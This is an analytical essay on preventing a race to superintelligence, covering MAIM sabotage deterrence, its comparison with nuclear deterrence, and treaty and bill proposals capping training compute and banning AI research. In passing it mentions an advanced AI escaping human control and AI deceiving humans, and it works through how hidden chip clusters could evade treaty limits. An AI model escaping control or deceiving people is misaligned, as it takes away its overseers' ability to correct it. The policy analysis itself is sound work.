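Some simple algebra shows what this argument depends on. Let p be the chance that sabotage stops the project, G the gain from succeeding, and L whatever the state loses in an attack beyond the project itself. Compared with halting, racing pays on average when:

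(1 − p) × G > p × L

If L is zero, racing is worthwhile whenever sabotage has any chance of failing, which is the RAND objection. If G is ten times L, sabotage has to succeed more than about 91% of the time to make racing not worthwhile. Abecassis similarly argues that the prize is so large that only delaying a rival will not deter it, so the enforcer has to add punishment, which is more dangerous.

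L is probably not zero, though. A state that gave up recursions would keep its data centres and the income from its other AI work, both of which it might lose in a physical strike if it raced. The objection is much stronger against covert sabotage, which spoils one training run and leaves the chips intact.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond by lowering the standard. They argue that MAIM could be useful even against a rival that will not be deterred, because the rival would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise have spent on research. If the threats focused on the most reckless methods, the rival might also choose safer ones. These benefits are real but fall well short of preventing superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja do think that, in practice, no state expecting such a response would race at all costs.

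Their confidence depends on Abecassis's last condition, that the target responds to costs and benefits. He sees arguments on both sides. Leaders often avoid large gambles, and a high chance of losing a huge investment might be enough to stop them. But a government that thinks its rival is about to win may accept risks it would normally refuse. Private companies also do most of the work, and a government may let them carry on because it fears intervening would make it lose the race.

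### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM invites comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD). Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made MAD work and find that MAIM lacks them or may lack them. Leaving aside the clear trigger, and combining two features that concern retaliation, their comparison runs as follows:

| Feature | Nuclear attack | AI projects and sabotage |
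|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Each side can see missiles coming in time to respond | A project may be hidden, or visible but hard to interpret |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | The victim may not know who attacked |
| Retaliation | Enough weapons would survive to guarantee a devastating reply | Nobody knows whether a response would be possible or would work |
| Control | Weapons stay inert until somebody launches them | An advanced AI might escape human control |
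| Shared understanding | Both sides know what would follow an attack | Governments have not adopted MAIM's principles |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM was never meant to work by retaliation. A state sabotages a project because the project looks dangerous, whether or not the state has been attacked, so it does not need an arsenal that can survive an attack. The saboteur does not need to be identified either, since the prospect of losing a project can deter a government regardless of who is responsible. They consider the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons a closer comparison.

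This addresses the doubts about retaliation and most of those about attribution. It leaves the doubts about visibility and about whether an attack would succeed, which matter more for prevention than for revenge. The commenter who defended MAIM agreed that these two weaknesses make it less stable than MAD, but thought they mattered little while AI companies had terrible security and only a few data centres were at the frontier.

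Mazarr's more fundamental objection is that the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to. He would rather have states promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and hide, disperse and fortify their own so that they are hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Mazarr's RAND colleague Mueller, also proposes to deter conflict by making American AI more resilient.

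Mazarr's plan is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and a state cannot follow both. His plan makes sense if superintelligence emerges gradually and unevenly, as he expects, because then no single moment gives one side total power. But if a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one, the same fortifications would protect the project that everyone else most needed to stop.

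### Knowing when to strike

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that deterrence depends on rivals seeing each other's progress accurately, and that they probably won't. Satellites and trade records can reveal chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much as either. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials and many developers in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, having spent far less than American companies had on comparable models. Progress may also come in bursts too short for spies to understand in time, and they would have to watch a dozen or more laboratories, each with several sites.

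A spy who can see whether a rival is close to superintelligence can often steal the means of reaching it, so the target may not accept being watched, even for the sake of stability. Access would also be uneven. Arnold thinks China can penetrate American laboratories more easily than the United States can penetrate Chinese ones, although many Chinese companies release their models openly, which partly makes up for the difference.

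He distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, a state might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China was racing to superintelligence. In a false negative, it might not notice a new kind of model until it was too late.

Letting any rival act alone means fewer missed recursions but more false alarms. To take invented figures, suppose 5% of suspicious projects are really recursions, and a state's spies correctly identify 90% of those but also raise a false alarm about 10% of the rest. For every 1,000 suspicious projects, they would flag 45 recursions and 95 harmless projects, so about one alarm in three would be right. If three such states watched independently and any of them could attack, they would catch practically all 50 recursions but also flag about 257 harmless projects, and only about one alarm in six would be right. Real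 agencies would often share the same mistaken evidence, but any system that lets the most alarmed observer decide will still tend to produce more false alarms.

Hendrycks and Khoja think any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and they propose to reduce the danger through talks, inspections and an escalation ladder that begins with small steps. The ladder helps because a false alarm that leads only to more spying does little harm, and the extra spying may correct it. It is less useful in a fast recursion, when a state that starts at the bottom may run out of time to escalate.

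### Which premises are still in dispute?

Delaney's review, written after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, reduces the argument to three steps and estimates the probability of each. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

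Delaney describes the 25% figure as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more, but his second step already includes that delay. On his numbers, the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then gives way. The result also depends heavily on the estimate for each step. It would be 51% if every step were put at 80%, and about 13% if every step were put at 50%.

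On the first step, people disagree about whether even a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal. Delaney thinks an attempt might leave dozens of warheads usable. He also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so China might not anticipate the danger. The second step depends on whether fear of retaliation would outweigh fear of domination, and on whether China could instead keep up by stealing American models. The third depends partly on whether American developers could continue underground or spread training across many sites, and partly on politics, since a president who accepted the reasoning might still be unwilling to look weak.

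Critics and defenders have come closer on the parallel with MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja now treat it as a teaching device and base their case on the features of AI itself. The broader dispute continues, and in October 2026 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still cited Abecassis alongside Hendrycks and colleagues for their "different views".

### The security window

Barnett and Scher explain that under MAIM, an AI project must be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing its models, but open enough for rival governments to follow its progress and sabotage it. Dangerous models will spread to people whom nobody can deter if security is too weak, but if it is too strong, rivals can't see or stop a recursion.

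This window exists only because the best intelligence agencies are much better at breaking in than criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same gap when they advise companies to defend against well-funded terrorists but not superpowers. No company can aim for that level of security very precisely, because fixing a flaw to keep out a criminal gang also keeps out any spy who was using it, and a company rarely knows how close a foreign agency has come to getting in.

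Security is only one of the factors that must stay in balance. Barnett and Scher say that rivals must be able to detect a dangerous project and respond within its breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Governments could lengthen that time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, and could improve visibility by allowing mutual inspections. Barnett and Scher observe that, with enough such measures, deterrence starts to resemble an agreed halt.

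### AI hackers and the window

Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, but that AI might change this by making networks easier or harder to break into.

If AI agents could break into well-protected networks on their own at little cost, a state could try many times against many targets, which would make the lower rungs of the ladder easier to use. But once inside, a state that wanted to spoil a training run would still have to do lasting damage before the developers noticed and restored an earlier copy.

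Criminals could use the same kind of agent if they got one without its safeguards. The security window depends on a gap in skill between criminals and state intelligence agencies, and that gap would shrink. A company that left itself open to Chinese intelligence might then also be open to many other attackers.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and an AI company can use its newest model before anyone else has it. This is a problem for MAIM because the project that rivals most want to stop will usually have the best AI to defend it, while a state that has fallen behind, and so has the most reason to attack, will have to use weaker tools or steal better ones.

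Attackers or defenders could gain more, and either outcome is awkward for MAIM. If attackers do, companies will have to tighten their security against thieves and may also shut out foreign governments. If defenders do, cyberattacks will no longer work to enforce deterrence. A commenter on Delaney's review thought this might happen once AI agents could check all of a company's code and replace the employees whom foreign spies would otherwise recruit. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, since a rival that can still use a cyberattack is less likely to use missiles.

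## What does a treaty to halt superintelligence forbid?

Under MAIM, each state decides for itself which of its rivals' AI projects are too dangerous. A treaty would replace those judgements with written limits for every state that signs. The fullest example is the fifteen-article draft by Scher and colleagues, who call their figures guesses that need further study.

| Activity | Rule for members | What stays legal |
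|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence | Banned | Nothing |
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 FLOP; needs approval above 10^22 | Smaller runs, and some larger ones for approved purposes |
| Training an existing model further | Banned above 10^23 FLOP; needs approval above 10^22 | Smaller runs, and using the model as it is |
| Keeping AI chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only at declared sites | Smaller clusters anywhere |
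| Making AI chips | Only in monitored factories | Tracked sales to other members |
| AI research | Banned or monitored if it advances general AI or undermines inspection | Research on specific applications |

### The general ban

Article I requires members not to develop or deploy ASI "by any means", and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. They must also stop activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows where the point of no return lies and a developer might cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues cite an international ban on lasers designed to blind people as a precedent for banning a new technology in advance. That ban covers using the lasers in war and transferring them, but it doesn't stop a country from building one as a test, whereas a test of ASI could itself cause the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent.

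The legal definition in Article II differs from the usual one. It covers any AI whose superhuman cognitive performance would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The definition depends on the AI's ability, not its goals, so the ban includes an ASI that always obeyed its owners.

No inspector could safely test whether a model met this definition. The draft therefore adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI. A company could not defend itself by saying it only wanted a better chatbot. In practice, the treaty would restrict developers mainly through its numerical limits.

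### Limits on training

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. In post-training, developers adjust it, for example to follow instructions or write better programs.

The main limit is 10^24 FLOP for any training run. GPT-4 used more than ten times that amount, and DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a figure they thought was below the danger level with the algorithms of the time, with some room for better algorithms. They point out that earlier arms treaties also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

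The draft sets a stricter limit, 10^23 FLOP, on post-training, aimed at models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone could download many of them, so no government could recall every copy. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits how much they can change them. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the post-training limit would be a thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The definitions leave unclear whether the limit applies to each run or to all runs on the same model combined. If it applies to each run, a developer could get around it by splitting post-training into several runs.

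Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval even when they are below the other limits. Before the run, the developer must show the treaty's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need approval.

These figures have not changed since 2025. Scher and colleagues published a shorter version of the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, and its main text keeps the limits of 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP and 16 H100-equivalents. The post-training limit appears only in the appendices to the full draft, which the conference paper refers readers to. A later MIRI summary repeats all four numbers.

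### Limits on chips

Inspectors cannot enforce a training limit unless they know where large training runs could happen. Article V gives members 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in their territory and bring it into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Companies could keep their chips, and the largest data centres could stay where they were, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger data centre and use them remotely.

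Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit partly because of how long a secret training run would take. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second when it works with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but twice as fast to process. Suppose that 16 of these chips run at half their peak speed:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

Sixteen H100s running at full 16-bit speed would take about 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, running at half that speed per chip, would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. Using lower precision would not get around the limits, because the draft treaty counts every 8-bit operation in full.

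The owner of a hidden 16-chip cluster could therefore break the approval rule in a week, but would have to go unnoticed for two years to break the main training ban. A small group with a downloaded model could use the same cluster to pass the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

Someone could also try to combine several small clusters. Ten working together would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if the distance between them didn't slow them down. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have connections between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a task over any network. A lower chip limit would leave less room for cheating, but Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips would already be quite difficult to find. They suggest the limit might still have to fall to eight.

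Under Article VI, inspectors would monitor each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but selling chipmaking machines would require unanimous approval from the treaty's governing council. This is because chips last only a few years, whereas a country with its own factories could keep producing them long after it left the treaty. The council could also cap annual production to prevent anyone from stockpiling chips for a breakout, a dash for superintelligence by an actor who hopes to finish before others can stop it.

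Countries outside the treaty would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would even need permission to sell these countries other advanced chips, which the draft defines as any made with a 28-nanometre process or better. These restrictions are meant to encourage countries to join.

### What people could still do

People could keep using the AI services they already have. Data centres could run existing models as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody was using the chips for prohibited work. Otherwise, the owners would have to switch the chips off. Users could write whatever prompts they liked, because a prompt does not change a model's weights. Hobbyists could train small models without telling anyone.

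The technical body could exempt work it judged safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some exemptions could allow training above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Military and intelligence data centres could have less intrusive inspections, although Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair.

The exemptions for large runs are based on a model's intended purpose, even though the limit exists because of what a model might be able to do, which is hard to predict before training. A very large model trained to discover drugs might also turn out to be good at programming. Supervisors could reduce this risk by restricting the training data and testing the model as it developed, but they would need to watch an exempt run at least as closely as an ordinary one.

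### Why a compute limit wears out

Any fixed limit on FLOP weakens with algorithmic progress, as developers learn to get more out of the same computation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, developers could match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. That means training efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

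If training methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run at the treaty's limit would match a run made with today's methods of:

10^24 × *g*^*t* FLOP

Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year, a rate taken from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. After four years, a run at the limit would match one 81 times larger (3^4) using today's methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a sixfold yearly gain, which would make the problem much worse, multiplying to about 1,300 over four years.

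| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain | What a 10^24 run would match after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7 times | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models only | 9 times | 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

To get the sixfold figure, Ho and colleagues first combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then compared models built with the same methods at different sizes to find how much extra compute raises the score. Finally, they calculated that the best models had improved by 0.297 points a year beyond the gain from extra compute. Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points, so efficiency grew each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

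The sixfold estimate is shaky because it depends on only three model families, all Meta's LLaMA models. Taken separately, the families give yearly gains of about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also warn that progress may be faster for large training runs than for small ones, but they had too little data to test this. If progress is faster for large runs, models trained under a treaty limit might improve more slowly than the table suggests. All these rates also come from years when companies could do research freely and had more chips for it each year.

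Even the threefold rate would soon undermine the limit on clusters. To keep the same control over what people could build in secret, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.2 after four years (16 ÷ 81), which is roughly the capacity of a good home computer. At the sixfold rate, the limit would have to reach that level in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong even if it were possible.

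The draft has already lost some of its safety margin. Its main limit is based on the algorithms of August 2025. After 16 months of progress, a 10^24 run would be equivalent to a run about four times larger with those older algorithms if efficiency triples each year, or about eleven times larger if it grows sixfold each year. The treaty's technical body could lower the limits, but it does not exist yet.

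### How much compute do the best models need?

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess how far the best models are above the proposed limit. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. Many had used considerably less. He also wrote that recent gains in capability had come more from better algorithms than from extra compute.

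A model trained with 10^26 FLOP exceeds the draft's main limit of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of 100, so the treaty would have prevented such a model in 2026. But if training efficiency triples each year, developers could match that model with a legal 10^24 FLOP run in about 4.2 years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, they could do so in about 2.6 years. They could match a model trained with well under 10^26 FLOP even sooner.

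The news worried some supporters of compute limits. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored chips might soon become dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, and Nesov thought the strongest ones had probably used more than 10^26 FLOP.

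Nesov is right that the statement does not show that someone could train a frontier model on a few hidden chips. At half its peak 8-bit speed, a 16-chip cluster would need about 200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The threat to a treaty comes from further algorithmic progress, which may speed up. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, so capabilities could advance faster even if training runs did not grow much.

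### The research ban

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research to stop this progress. The broadest is research on training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it needs. The other three are ways to train a model across scattered sites or otherwise evade the limits, better ways to make AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Efficient chips make inspection harder because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

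Officials would classify each restricted project as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Members could not carry out, fund, publish or teach banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal unless it advanced general abilities.

Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban, AI could keep improving through better algorithms. Steady progress would at least give governments some warning that their limits were becoming less effective, but a sudden discovery might not. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that somebody will find an entirely different way to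 build AI with far fewer chips. Today's models learn from much more data than a person does, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

The ban's scope would be hard to decide. A researcher who helped a medical model learn from fewer examples might have found a method that also improves other models. The draft's list of restricted research mentions methods for training general-purpose AI, but its commentary says the ban must also cover better ways of running models after training. Safety research could also fall under the ban, since it often involves changing how models are trained.

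A publication ban might also face legal trouble in the United States. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some nuclear information is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Scher and colleagues use this as a precedent, but acknowledge that it may conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could settle the question.

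Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and decide what they may study. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would threaten freedom more, because it might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. They think narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries could limit abuse. This is a good reason to prefer the treaty to an uncontrolled race, if those are the only choices. It is less convincing as a defence of every part of the research ban, because a milder rule might slow algorithmic progress enough.

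One possibility is to limit the chips that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the role of such experiments in AI progress strengthens the case for regulating research compute. Karthik Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which is like Cotra's but gives labour slightly more weight:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

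Suppose a treaty cut experiment compute to a hundredth of its present level and left the number of researchers unchanged. Progress would slow to about an eighth of its former speed (100^0.45 ≈ 8), so a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become a gain of about 15%. After four years, a training run at the treaty's limit would match a run 1.7 times larger with today's methods, instead of one 81 times larger.

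The draft's training limits would not achieve this by themselves, because they apply to each run rather than to total compute across runs. A declared data centre with 10,000 H100s could finish a 10^22 FLOP experiment in about 33 minutes, so it could run more than 40 a day without approval. The draft counts a large search through training settings as training, which might bring some of these experiments under the limits, but a company could still test many unrelated ideas. A cap on total experiment compute would prevent much of this without making anyone's ideas illegal.

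But nobody has tested the formula on a cut as large as a hundredfold, and it describes research on today's methods. Limits on experiments would offer little protection against a small group whose new approach needs hardly any chips. Governments would probably still need to restrict research on evading the limits and on drastically reducing the compute needed for training. The case for a much wider ban, including one on teaching, is weaker until someone shows that limits on experiments would not be enough.

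### Why limit compute, and why start so early?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they chose to limit training compute because developers can calculate it before training starts, unlike a new model's abilities. A number is also harder to dispute than a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities". Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous, so they prefer one that is probably too low.

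Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure closer to capability that reflects how well a model predicts text before post-training begins. Developers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be at that stage. But it does not measure the gains from post-training, which also teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Pretraining loss could help inspectors notice that a model trained within the compute limit was unusually good, but a treaty could not rely on it alone.

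Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research, because a treaty would be harder to enforce afterwards. Before a dangerous model exists, inspectors only need to prevent large training runs, which require thousands of chips. Once one exists, they also have to check what people are doing with every copy. If the model can do AI research, it may find algorithms that make the limits on hardware useless.

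Waiting would make inspection harder in other ways. There would be more chips to find, and governments that came to see AI as vital to their security might build secret data centres. But stopping early would deprive the world of whatever benefits more capable general models might bring, possibly for decades. If the danger were much further away than Scher and colleagues think, much of that sacrifice would have been unnecessary.

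### Are existing models still safe to run?

The draft allows people to keep using existing models because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on preventing new training.

By December 2026 this was no longer true of the best models. METR had tentatively credited AI with about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, because Anthropic probably gave its researchers more chips as AI made them more productive, and the extra chips also sped up progress. Even 40% would be a substantial contribution to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves.

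The old judgement may still hold for the models it was about, but a treaty signed now would also permit the use of models released since then, unless negotiators changed the draft. Banning AI research would not be enough, because inspectors would have to find out whether an AI was doing it. One of their simplest technical checks is to link chips with slow cables, which would prevent training because, with 2025 methods, it requires much faster connections than running a finished model does. But slow cables would not stop an existing model from doing AI research.

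Negotiators could require companies to switch off their most capable models, or to let inspectors monitor what people use them for. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that such monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited, and perhaps impossible.

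## How do other caps and bans draw the line?

The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and leaves existing models in use. Other proposals set different limits, and some don't measure compute at all. A ban can depend on the size of a training run, what the finished model can do, or what its developers are trying to build, and many proposals combine these criteria.

### Caps on training runs

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote a draft treaty in 2023 whose main provision is a global cap on compute. Member states would have to prohibit all AI systems, civilian and military, above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could go ahead if they showed they were following suitable safeguards, such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits.

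The upper figure matches MIRI's, but Miotti's ban covers possessing and using a model as well as developing it, so members would have had to withdraw GPT-4. The lower figure, 10^21 FLOP, would affect far more people. One H100 running at half its peak speed reaches it in about 23 days, so a student with a single chip might have to satisfy a regulator.

The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, and would bind only countries that ratified it. Members would review the cap every year, because dangerous AI is likely to need less compute over time. They would still have to negotiate an international agency, which could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. A separate clause bans human-level AI however little compute it takes, and defines it as AI that matches people at a wide variety of intellectual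 tasks.

The treaty's definition of what counts toward the cap would need rewriting because it includes only 32-bit operations, and developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. On a literal reading, the cap would miss nearly all the arithmetic in a modern training run. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting 8-bit operations in full.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would set the cap a thousand times higher. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes banning training runs above 10^27 FLOP and preventing any AI system from running at more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak output of 100,000 H100s. National laws would impose both caps, and lifting them would take an international agreement.

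Below the caps, Aguirre's rules depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is. A developer whose system was strong in all three would need a regulator to approve its safety plan before training the system. The developer would also be strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay for any harm the system did, even if the developer had been careful.

By late 2026, 10^27 FLOP looked like a loose limit. Most of that year's Claude models would have been under it by at least a factor of ten, even though Anthropic's progress was speeding up. Aguirre's other rules would have had to provide most of the restraint.

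### A cap with oversight

In 2025, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let companies continue development above the compute threshold. Crossing the threshold would lead to audits of the model, the developer's information security and how the developer is run. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee these audits through an international network and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover private companies, governments and armed forces, and would need both the United States and China as members.

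A company that wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP cannot start under Miotti's treaty until the agency lifts the ban, however good its safety work. Under the conditional treaty, it can start, and the institutes need a reason to stop it. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, because a halt makes the company wait while a cap with oversight lets it proceed.

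The conditional treaty therefore depends on good audits, and on institutes that are willing to act on them. The Observatory cites a numerical standard from nuclear power, where American regulators aim to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they have long records of how pumps and valves fail. Nobody has such records for superintelligence, so the institutes would have to rely on judgement when they told a company to abandon a project worth billions of dollars, and the company would dispute that judgement.

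But governments might find this treaty easier to accept, because they would give up little until an audit found something alarming. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that large economies have resisted climate agreements that would cost them more than other countries. Countries that lead in AI have the same reason to resist a halt.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI. The ban depends on what an AI can do, and the pause depends on compute.

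Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second definition is close to the one in the MIRI draft. The first could cover much weaker systems, depending on which humans a court chose for the comparison. A model might beat the average adult at most written tasks and still be worse than an expert at nearly all of them.

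The sponsors had originally planned a broader ban. Almost three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the coming bill, had extended the ban to AI that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have covered most of what people mean by AGI.

The introduced bill would also ban AI with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside their own company, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first trait is the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed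 by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and an AI modifying its own functions.

The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

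The bill would begin with a halt and move to a cap with oversight once the government had hired staff and written rules, whether or not anyone had found that advanced AI had become safe. The halt could therefore last for years if Congress underfunded the department, or end before researchers had learned anything new about controlling AI if the government moved quickly.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violators could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) says the sponsors also planned a "corporate death penalty" and wanted the new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That last duty assumes that people could still destroy a superintelligence after it was built.

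### Would the bill outlaw AI already in use?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would make today's leading models illegal. It cites the bill's sponsors, who said when they introduced it that current models could get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits.

The criticism seems right. The clause covers AI that can automate research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can. It also covers AI that "greatly" accelerates research, though lawyers could argue about whether a doubling of Anthropic's pace counts. The trait of deceiving humans might cover even more models, since a chatbot that can write convincing dialogue for a con artist can presumably deceive someone.

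Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A small model built only to read X-rays would probably fall outside both the pause and the ban. A general-purpose model that helps biologists might not, because the same model may be good at hacking or AI research. The new agency was supposed to oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, but it would be hard to remove a model's skill at AI research without making it worse at ordinary programming.

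Some of the bill's supporters may welcome the loss of today's best models. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity and thinks "an existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely result of the current path. Anyone who agrees with Scholz has little reason to protect existing products. But a law that shuts down services people use every day should do so openly and set a date for switching them off. Under this bill, companies might have to wait for a court to decide whether they were breaking the law.

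Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Since a new model's abilities are hard to predict, anyone who trains a large one knows that it might have a banned trait. Penalizing recklessness is harsh, but without some penalty for taking the risk, a ban on capabilities would do little until the dangerous model existed.

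Other critics accept part of the plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, writes in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps even for several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. He was responding to the broader version that the sponsors announced first.

### Why a national ban is different from a treaty

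The bill would bind only people and companies subject to American law, and no international body would enforce it. Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but they might not reach any. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would soon lose its lead under such a pause.

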